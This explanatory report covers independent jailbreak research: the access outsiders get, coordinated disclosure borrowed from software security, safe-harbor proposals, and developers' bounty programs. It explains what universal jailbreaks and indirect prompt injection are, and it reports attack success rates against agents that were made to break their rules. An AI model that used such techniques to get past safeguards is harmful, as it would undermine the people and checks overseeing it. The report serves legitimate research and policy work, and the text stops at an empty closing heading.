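# Independent Jailbreak Research: Access, Disclosure and Legal Protection

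## How outsiders test AI models, and the disclosure rules borrowed from software security

In independent jailbreak research, people outside the companies that build AI models look for ways past safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Many also run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks requests or outputs that look harmful, and monitor accounts or limit who may use a model.

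A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a developer might train a homework helper to give hints but never final answers. A pupil asks for the answer to problem 7 and gets a hint, then rewords the request so that it no longer looks like homework and gets the answer. This jailbreak is small because it unlocked a single answer. If the same rewording works for every problem in the book, the pupil has a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behavior. Anyone who learns of a universal jailbreak can use it without finding a new trick for each question, which matters more when the blocked class is weapons design than when it is algebra.

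People in the field usually call this kind of testing red-teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military wargames in which some of the military's own forces played the enemy. Computer security adopted the term, and AI companies followed. It now covers testing by salaried staff, hired experts, crowdworkers and hobbyists. The developer is the company that makes a model and controls access to it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) sorts testers by their distance from the developer: in-house teams, contractors, and people with no contract. An independent researcher neither works for the developer nor takes its direction.

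### What access outsiders have

What a tester can find depends heavily on what the tester can reach. Outsiders get at models in five main ways:

- An ordinary account. Anyone who signs up for a chat product can type requests and read the replies, with every safeguard in place. The findings are realistic, but the work is slow, and the tester has agreed to usage terms under which the developer can close the account.
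- A paid API (application programming interface). The tester's own program sends requests to the model and collects the replies, thousands of them if the budget allows, which makes it possible to count how often a technique works. The developer still sets the terms and can still cut the tester off.
- A vetted research program. The developer checks who the applicants are and what they plan, then grants something ordinary customers lack, such as permission to send requests that would normally bring a ban, or a version of the model with some safeguards off.
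- Pre-release testing under contract. The developer brings in outside experts before launch, usually under a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI recruited more than 50 for GPT-4 ahead of its release in March 2023, according to Gillespie and colleagues, who add that companies often pay such experts in API credits or reputation rather than money.
- Downloadable weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Where a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, look inside it and retrain it. There is no account to close, and the filters around the developer's own service are absent.

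*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that even teams of specialists usually had only API access, though some worked with models that had no guardrails. Access and time affected the results. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Six cases from the field's first years, drawn from what companies chose to publish, are thin evidence about the industry, but they are a reason not to read much into a large number of testers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, tried to get harmful content out of the largest language models. They were a far more varied group than a company's own staff, but each had far less time.

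### How software security came to handle flaws

Most proposals about what these testers should do with their findings come from computer security, which has argued over the same problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the maker, publish it or keep it secret. In the 1990s many researchers chose full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once, often on a mailing list such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Supporters argued that vendors ignored private reports as long as nobody else knew about the flaw, and that users could not protect themselves from a flaw they had never heard of. The drawback was that attackers could read the same reports.

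In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor first and publishes after a set period for repair, called the disclosure window. Without this deadline, a vendor could keep the flaw secret by never fixing it.

The usual example is the 90-day deadline that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors. From 2021 the team added up to 30 days for users to install the fix if the vendor produced it in time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of that rule on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a fix exists, and the window will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details for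 a month after the patch protects hardly anyone. The cut comes in steps because vendors objected that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich bases her argument on her team's caseload, which includes several bugs a week in products that once yielded a few a year, but she gives no count of how often attackers found the bugs first.

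Anthropic has moved in the same direction for bugs that its Claude models find in other people's software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the default disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a pause that Project Zero has dropped as useless. Anyone who proposes 90 days for jailbreaks "as in software" is therefore following a deadline that its best-known user is giving up.

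Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Netscape ran an early one in 1995. The program for curl, a free tool that moves data across the internet and is built into many other products, worked well for years. The Stack reported that it produced about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000 in rewards. Then low-quality reports, many of them written with AI, overwhelmed the maintainers, who ended the payments in January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, confirmed that reports would go through the bounty platform HackerOne again from March, without payment.

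This system depends on two shared methods of record-keeping. The first is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number that gives each flaw one name everyone can use. Two employees of MITRE, an American research organization, proposed the idea in a January 1999 paper, and the public list opened that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. By 2024, more than 400 organizations in 40 countries could issue the numbers, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. The list is under strain. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported more than 67,000 new entries for 2026 by mid-September, with AI contributing to the rise, and noted that the US government contract behind the program nearly lapsed in 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, put the year's total above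 100,000 by 18 November. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly pace roughly doubled in the autumn.

The other is the severity score, a rating of how dangerous a flaw is, which organizations use to decide how fast to respond. The standard one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a non-profit called FIRST maintains. A scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attack works over a network, how complex it is, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. In the current versions, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is "High" and 9.0 or above is "Critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which scores CVE entries, cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". NVD's scorers rate only a flaw's innate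 characteristics, and when a vendor withholds the details, they assume the worst, which can raise the score to 10.0.

### One bug, from discovery to patch

A flaw found in curl in 2023 shows how the parts relate. On 14 February 2020 Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, merged a rewrite of the code that connects through a proxy, an intermediary server. The rewrite meant that a slow connection could erase the program's record that a website's name was too long to pass on. The program then copied the name into a block of memory that might be too small for it, and the excess overwrote adjacent memory. An attacker could use that to crash the program or perhaps to run commands on the victim's machine. By Stenberg's count the mistake went unnoticed for 1,315 days, in code with more than 20 billion installations. The project's automated code checkers never caught it, though Stenberg (2023) admits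 in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* that better tests could have.

Jay Satiro, a contributor, reported the flaw on 30 September 2023 and wrote the patch himself. According to curl's official record, *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), the project told the people who package curl for Linux and similar systems on 3 October, so that they could prepare updates. It released the repaired version and the full explanation together on 11 October. The process took eleven days, well within any of the windows above. A reader commented under Stenberg's post that a publicly visible Red Hat patch had revealed the flaw a few hours early. Satiro received $4,660, then the largest bounty curl had paid.

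Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38545*, a page from the company behind a widely used version of Linux, lists three severity scores for the curl bug: 8.1 from Red Hat, 8.8 from the entry on cve.org and 9.8 from NVD. The three scorers agreed on the damage but not on how hard the attack was. Red Hat rated the attack complex because curl's command-line tool is safe under its default settings. The cve.org score is based on the assumption that the victim must do something first. NVD assumed neither obstacle, so its score was "Critical" while the other two were "High".

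The release on 11 October did not protect everyone. NVD's *CVE-2023-38545* lists versions of Windows, Fedora Linux and NetApp's storage software among the affected products, and each company had to ship its own update, which users then had to install. Willis (2025) uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the first part of that delay, when a fix exists but the products that depend on the code have not yet included it. To shorten this gap, Project Zero began a trial of publishing in stages in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would announce which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details.

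### What is different about models

The curl bug was a mistake in particular lines of code, and it happened every time the right conditions were met. A language model, however, can answer the same request differently on each try. Suppose a technique works 2% of the time and the tries are independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once, but a developer who repeats the prompt five times to confirm the report has a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports of bad outputs to state how often they appear.

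A technique may also work on many companies' models. Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one developer's model is often present in others. The curl project knew whom to warn about its flaw because the thousands of affected products contained the same code, but rival developers' models have no such shared code to show which are affected. Researchers who report a flaw may tell only one developer, and if they publish after that developer fixes it, they expose the other developers' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, urged programs to decide in advance whether they accept universal jailbreaks, who would assess them, and how long the disclosure window should be when a flaw affects every customer of an API.

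Fixing a flaw can also inconvenience legitimate users. Curl's fix was to return an error for any name over 255 bytes, which hardly any legitimate user would notice because the internet's naming system stops at 253. The homework helper is harder to fix. Its developer could train it to refuse anything that resembles the pupil's rewording, but teachers writing worksheets may phrase their requests in much the same way and would lose a useful tool. So a developer who knows exactly how a jailbreak works may still choose to block only part of it.

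Whether a fix reaches every user depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once, with no patch gap, an advantage curl's maintainers never had. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Old copies of curl linger too, but their owners generally want the update, whereas a person who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the version that a jailbreak works on.

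Finally, much of what testers find in models doesn't fit the categories used in software security. An AI flaw is any undesirable behavior worth reporting, while a security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's intended security limits. People disagree about which of the two a jailbreak is. The label matters in practice because, according to Longpre and Appel, developers that include AI in their bounties often pay only for security vulnerabilities.

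One dispute is over who may test AI models, and on whose terms. Anyone who tests through an account or an API can do so only as long as the developer allows it, and usage terms that forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can, if read broadly, prohibit the research itself. A 2024 open letter asked developers to commit to not punishing good-faith research, meaning testing intended to improve safety or security and designed to avoid harm. Developers have mostly preferred to run their own programs under rules they write.

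The other dispute is over what researchers may publish, and when. Early exercises followed no common practice. Testers made examples of harmful behavior public in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises so that others could use them to test their models. After another exercise, which concerned national security, it withheld the specifics as too sensitive and began a pilot scheme to tell the affected parties privately.

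## The case for a safe harbor for independent researchers

The 2024 open letter came with a paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), by 23 researchers who had run into developers' rules in their own work. The paper starts from the problem that rules written to stop misuse also forbid checking whether misuse is possible. A usage policy forbids customers to ask a model for weapons advice, hate speech and similar material, but asking is the direct way to find out whether the model will supply it. Under these rules, the developer can close the account of a researcher who asks, or sue for breach of the terms.

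The authors don't think developers' own research programs solve this problem. Developers choose who gets in, some applicants never hear back, and people in the field have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. Researchers who fear a ban may also pick tamer subjects, such as text instead of images. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors concede that it leaves out everyone the rules had already deterred. But their main complaint rests on the developers' terms, which anyone can read.

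A safe harbor for AI research has a precedent in social media. In 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, proposed one for journalists and academics who study platforms, after several platforms had used their terms of service to shut them out. Longpre and colleagues expect AI companies to have even more control over who can study them. Unlike public posts, a chatbot's replies are visible only to the account holder and the company, so outsiders need an account to study them.

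### What each side promises

The paper proposes that developers make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbor, whose draft wording commits the developer not to threaten or bring legal action against a good-faith researcher who follows its disclosure policy. The developer also treats the research as authorized under US computer-crime law, makes no copyright claim over getting around technical protections, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the developer will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

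The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. It is separate from the legal safe harbor because a company could keep its promise not to sue and still lock a researcher out. Under this commitment, the developer makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, and does not limit research because the results might hurt the company. The developer also offers an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, hears appeals against suspensions, and restores accounts it penalized wrongly.

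In return, the researcher tests only the systems that the developer has put in scope, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The researcher must not disrupt the service, harm its users or look for other people's data. A researcher who comes across such data by accident must stop, report it and delete every copy. These duties come almost unchanged from software security, but both promises apply more broadly than they would there. They cover any behavior that the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks that don't put any computer at risk.

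The protection depends on what counts as good faith and who decides. The proposal takes its definition from the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research and widens it to AI. The tester's only purpose must be to find or fix flaws. The proposal's most important condition for the legal safe harbor is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic at the time each reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. Under such a clause, a researcher can't know whether she is protected until the company whose flaws she exposed decides.

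The paper proposes judging the researcher's conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. That is fairer, but a researcher who has to prove good faith in court must pay a lawyer even if they win.

Courts are too slow to help a researcher whose account has been suspended, so the authors propose two other ways to protect access. In the first, universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers, would vet their own people in advance, give them API keys and answer for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. The second is for developers who will not let anyone else help decide who gets access. They would publish their criteria, reply to applicants within a set time and give reasons, and ideally let outsiders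 review the appeals.

### One suspended account

Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit wants to know how often a popular chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to people who describe an eating disorder. She plans 1,000 test conversations. She has run 400, and found dangerous advice in 30, when the developer's monitoring flags her account and the developer suspends it.

Without a safe harbor, the researcher has broken the usage policy, and the developer doesn't have to give her a reason or a hearing. She could publish the 30 conversations she saved, but she would risk a lawsuit. She can't finish the test, and if she uses the same account for other projects, those stop too.

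If she has only the legal safe harbor, she reports the 30 conversations, waits the 90 days and publishes under her own name without fear of a lawsuit from the developer. But her account stays closed, so her estimate of 7.5% is based on 400 conversations instead of 1,000. When the developer announces a fix, she must either trust the announcement or borrow someone else's login to test it.

With both, she can appeal. A reviewer who does not work for the developer reads her test plan and report and finds that she kept to the rules. The developer restores her account, she runs the remaining 600 conversations, and after the fix she repeats the whole set to see whether the rate has fallen. She still loses days or weeks, because the developer promised only reasonable efforts and a way to correct mistakes. If her nonprofit had registered her in advance, the monitoring team might have recognized her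 key and never suspended her.

The outcome would be different if she had been testing whether an image generator would produce illegal images. Producing some kinds of images is a crime in some places regardless of motive, and a company can waive only its own civil claims. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask governments to write rules for such testing.

### What developers offered in 2024, and what they changed

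Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and found that none fully protected outside research. Existing legal safe harbors generally covered traditional security problems, such as a way to access someone else's account. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" but made no explicit legal promise. Midjourney warned in its terms that it would pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process.

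The comparison covers companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice. The authors found OpenAI's enforcement often lax, but they also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

The open letter made two requests based on the paper, and DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes both. The signatories wanted a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research done under established disclosure rules. They also wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, partly to prevent "counterproductive account suspensions" and partly so that companies could not choose their own evaluators. To indemnify someone usually means to cover their losses, but the paper's draft wording offers less, since developers would not pay researchers' legal bills under it.

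*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for policymakers by six of the original authors, reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed in support of a safe harbor. It also describes two changes by AI developers. In response to an early draft of the original paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. After the original paper's release, Anthropic began paying outsiders for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, though Klyman and colleagues don't claim that the paper caused this. As of February 2025, they still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

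Later changes have gone the same way. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, which widens what outsiders can report. Developers have changed less about who judges the research and how much testing they will accept. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy describes good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and limits researchers to the minimum needed to prove that it exists. By that standard, one dangerous reply about dieting might be enough, and it would be hard to justify the other 399 conversations needed to measure how often such replies occur.

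### From a proposal to standard wording

A company lawyer who likes the idea of a safe harbor still has to write one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy, supplies legal language that developers can adopt, along with a checklist to help outside evaluators work in good faith and report responsibly. (It also proposes a standard flaw report and a center to pass reports on.)

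Longpre and Appel write in their summary that a developer should commit to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This seems to shift the burden to the developer, which would need a reason to act, whereas under the 2024 version researchers had to be ready to justify what they had done. Under the 2025 proposal, developers would also accept anonymous reports and keep talking with the sender while they reproduce and fix the flaw, which a plain company email address does not support. That would help a tester who fears losing her account, at least if the developer can't match the prompts in her report to its own logs.

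HackerOne, the bounty platform, then put a standard text in front of its customers. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a companion to the "Gold Standard" safe harbor for ordinary software that it had introduced in 2022. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes these commitments:

- It treats good-faith AI research as authorized activity, provided that the research concerns an AI system the company owns or controls and that the researcher reports it while the program is active. Whether this protects someone who tests, finds nothing and has nothing to report is unclear.
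- It exempts the research from any terms of service or usage policy that would get in the way, "on a limited basis".
- It will not sue, and it will not report the researcher, presumably to the authorities. Both promises hold even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. The promise not to report goes beyond the 2024 draft.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will make known that the research was in good faith, so far as it has the information and if the researcher asks.
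- It defines good-faith AI research much as the 2024 paper did, but adds examples of conduct that may fall outside: holding back findings until somebody pays, doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competitor.
- It speaks only for its own systems. Other companies "are not bound by this safe harbor statement", and a researcher who is unsure about a plan should ask first.

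No clause covers suspended accounts. A researcher could argue, perhaps correctly, that a company that has waived its usage policy has no grounds to ban her for breaking it. But the company has not promised to give her a hearing or restore her account, so the dieting researcher would be in roughly the same position as under the legal safe harbor alone.

The statement also does not specify who decides what counts as good faith. In its guidance to customers, HackerOne takes much the same position as Longpre and colleagues. It advises that a company should not decide this alone or withdraw protection after the fact, and that the two sides should look to best practices and standards if they disagree. A company that adopted the statement could ignore this advice without violating the statement's terms.

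The launch announcement named no adopters of the AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbor. There seems to be no public list of adopters, although each one gets a badge on its program page. Adoption is opt-in, and once a company has turned the protection on, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off.

The older safe harbor is on by default for new programs, but almost four years after its introduction, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it at only 171 of the 590 programs visible to a logged-in researcher, or 29%. The figure is rough, since pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and has not released the underlying data. It gives little reason to expect most programs to choose the AI version unprompted.

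### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

European regulators have gone further in one respect, because their text protects accounts as well as researchers. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, final since July 2025, gives them a way to meet those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

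A company that signs this chapter agrees to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its models after release. Access covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning that each produces before answering. Models no riskier than one that has already passed assessment are exempt. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators and may not train its models on their tests without permission. Companies must also complete a full risk assessment before release. A separate appendix requires outside evaluators to take part in the testing for that assessment, unless the model qualifies for the same exemption or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

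Signatories come closest to offering a safe harbor when they promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety, or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of the findings.

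A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. A company could argue that any universal jailbreak that unlocks weapons advice meets this condition.

The Code gives evaluators a legal promise, a technical promise and a binding deadline for the company together, but it lets the company choose the evaluators. The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means people the company has accepted under its own criteria. A researcher with an ordinary account and 400 conversations about dieting is probably not one of them. Published criteria are better than access through personal contacts at OpenAI, but the developer still controls admission, which Longpre and colleagues had objected to.

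The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Midjourney and Inflection, the other three companies in the 2024 comparison, are not on the list. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. A signatory that bans an evaluator for publishing would therefore risk losing its main evidence of compliance with the Act, so it would face more pressure than a company that breaks a voluntary promise on HackerOne.

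### Objections and replies

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protections depend on what people do, so someone who wants weapons advice cannot gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher. A person who never reports a flaw, or who uses the output to hurt somebody, has broken the conditions and is as exposed to legal action as before. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the Knight First Amendment Institute post that some of them wrote to launch the letter, adds that the present rules keep honest researchers away from flaws that malicious users exploit anyway, since malicious users ignore the terms.

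Judging researchers by how they behaved works well for the legal safe harbor, because a lawsuit comes after the event anyway and the developer loses nothing by waiting. The approach is much weaker for the technical safe harbor, which requires the developer to keep an account open during testing. If the model gives the account holder a usable weapon recipe, a later finding of bad faith can't undo the disclosure.

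Longpre and colleagues complain that companies block a suspended user's credit card and email address, which makes it hard to open a new account. But this must slow down malicious users as well as honest ones. They concede part of this point when they write that exemptions from moderation may need review in advance. Advance review looks hard to avoid for the most dangerous subjects. For dieting advice, where any single reply does little harm in a researcher's hands, an appeal afterwards should be enough.

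Intent is also hard to judge. The dieting researcher's 400 prompts could look the same to a monitoring system as prompts from someone who wants the advice. The proposed solution is to rely on what a reviewer can check: whether and when she filed a report, whether she kept the details confidential, and whether she touched anyone else's data. But both the 2024 paper and HackerOne's statement include purpose in their definitions of good faith, so a company that wants to deny protection can always question the researcher's motives. HackerOne's advice to consult best practices helps less in AI than in software security, because AI testers still disagree about basics. Longpre and colleagues found that impressions varied widely even on whether to notify a company before publishing.

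Vetting by universities and nonprofits would spare the developer most of these judgments. A university knows its own staff and would lose its access if they abused it. But this favors people who belong to institutions over hobbyists, who have no university to vouch for them. The paper also warns that companies may work with only a few partners or exclude those that criticize them. It proposes a starting network that would include foreign universities and AI nonprofits such as EleutherAI, but developers would still have to agree.

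The last objection is that a safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. A jailbreak often works on several developers' models, so a careful researcher who tests five of them needs a promise from each developer. Many chatbots also run on another company's model. An airline that adopts HackerOne's statement can waive its own terms, but not those of the developer whose model its chatbot uses. HackerOne hopes that standard wording will help, as Creative Commons licenses did for copyright. It would at least save researchers from reading five different policies, but it wouldn't protect them from a company that doesn't adopt it.

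Klyman and colleagues argue that if developers do not offer safe harbors voluntarily, policymakers should require them, as the EU already does for independent research on social media platforms. Such a law would bind companies that refuse to offer safe harbors, but it would not automatically bind prosecutors. The Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Longpre and colleagues think that a similar policy statement could protect AI testers from criminal charges, but that guaranteeing that protection may require a statute.

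## The case for testing through developers' own programs

Developers that offer no general safe harbor still want outsiders to attack their models, but they prefer to choose the testers, set the rules and receive the findings confidentially.

The argument for testing through developers' own programs is that a jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it. Anthropic uses this idea in its draft severity score for jailbreaks that help with hacking. One of the score's four parts measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum for that part, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. On this view, a confidential report reduces the danger immediately, even before the developer has fixed anything.

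A developer can also give trusted testers information it can't make public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving two government testing bodies direct access to the scores from the company's safety classifiers. A tester with an ordinary account learns only whether a request got through, but with the scores, the government teams could see how close each attempt came and refine the next one. The scores would be just as useful to attackers, so a developer can't publish them. Invited testers can also test safeguards before release, while a safe harbor for testing public models helps only afterward.

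Reading reports also takes work, and an open program that pays can be overwhelmed by bad submissions, as curl's was. Payment should attract people who would not otherwise spend weeks on a problem that may have no solution, or who might otherwise sell what they found to someone else.

### How a jailbreak bounty works

An ordinary bug bounty pays for whatever flaws people happen to find. Most jailbreak bounties are closer to an exam, in which the developer sets the questions and the tester looks for one technique that gets them all answered:

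1. The tester applies. Anthropic looks for experienced red-teamers or people who have already found jailbreaks. For its 2025 biology bounties OpenAI invited specialists it trusted and reviewed applications from others.
2. The tester accepts the terms. OpenAI's biology bounties required a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, replies, findings and communications.
3. The developer opens access, often to a model or classifier that it has not released, so that attempts which would normally bring a ban are allowed.
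4. The developer supplies a fixed set of questions that the model ought to refuse. They range across the blocked subject, so that a trick suited to one question is not enough. For the homework helper, the set might be ten problems from ten different chapters.
5. The tester searches for a single technique that works on the whole set. OpenAI also required each attempt to start from a fresh chat and to avoid setting off its moderation.
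6. Judges decide whether the answers are good enough. Getting the model to say something is not sufficient, because a jailbroken model may give vague or wrong answers. Anthropic compared the level of detail with what the same model would provide without safeguards.
7. The developer pays, sometimes only the first person to succeed, and uses the winning technique to improve its safeguards.

The exam format turns "universal" into something a judge can measure. It also means that the developer decides beforehand which failures count.

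### Anthropic's bounties and its public trial

Anthropic has run the longest series of these programs, mainly to test its constitutional classifiers, which are safety classifiers based on a written list of principles about which content to allow or block. In August 2024 it moved from paying for safety flaws in its released models to testing a system it had not yet deployed, and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

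*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over about two months trying to make an early guarded system answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single technique that worked on all ten, but the system used a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. The team then built a lighter version. Compared with an unguarded model, it refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and used about 24% more computing.

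Anthropic opened the lighter version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, and the public's was built to refuse less, so comparing their results can't settle which way of recruiting works better. The public trial does count against the idea that only vetted people produce useful results, because participants found a serious flaw in a week, in a version cheap enough to deploy.

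Anthropic nevertheless went back to inviting testers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and explained that a closed program let Anthropic give testers timely feedback. Testing ran until 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4, without saying whether anyone had won a reward. It also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or other public forums. This is sensible, since no non-disclosure agreement covers those jailbreaks.

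The company's later model, Claude Fable 5, went through an external bounty before its 2026 launch. According to SecurityWeek, testers spent over 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. After a reported jailbreak led to a temporary shutdown of the model, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported this when the US government lifted its export controls. The program accepts potential jailbreaks of the released model, so it is more like an ordinary bounty than an exam. Anthropic's announcement did not mention a reward.

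### OpenAI, 0din and Gray Swan

OpenAI ran two biology bounties in the summer and autumn of 2025, first on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, and then on GPT-5. Each offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of the bounty's questions on biological and chemical dangers. A team that needed several jailbreaks to get all ten answers could win $10,000. The second prize is a good idea because someone planning real harm wouldn't care how many jailbreaks it took.

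0din, which Mozilla launched in 2024, buys jailbreaks and other flaws in models developed by many other companies. At launch, it paid between $500 and $15,000 depending on severity. A researcher can therefore sell a finding without an invitation from the company whose model she has broken, but 0din can't promise her that the company won't close her account.

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs public competitions on its Arena platform. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the work has changed since the first contest in September 2024, which targeted chatbots. Contestants jailbroke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but contestants usually jailbroke them within about a day.

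Agents, models that browse the web and act for a user, have since become the main target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier Arena competition in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents. More than 60,000 made an agent break its rules. That is only about 3%, but attackers can try as often as they like, and nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

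Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an agent will read while doing another task. The agents worked in simulated environments that Gray Swan had tested for escape routes. The rules require a human participant to operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that does something it shouldn't.

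The public Arena uses only models with their guardrails on. For some private contests, Gray Swan gives vetted participants models without guardrails, under non-disclosure agreements. Beginners can train on the public site, earn certificates and hope for an invitation to paid work, so the two levels form a kind of career path. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Gray Swan may need that path. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's Discord channel, and he said that number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. Fredrikson's business recruits testers, so he has reason to stress their scarcity, but his explanation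 is plausible.

### Testing by invitation

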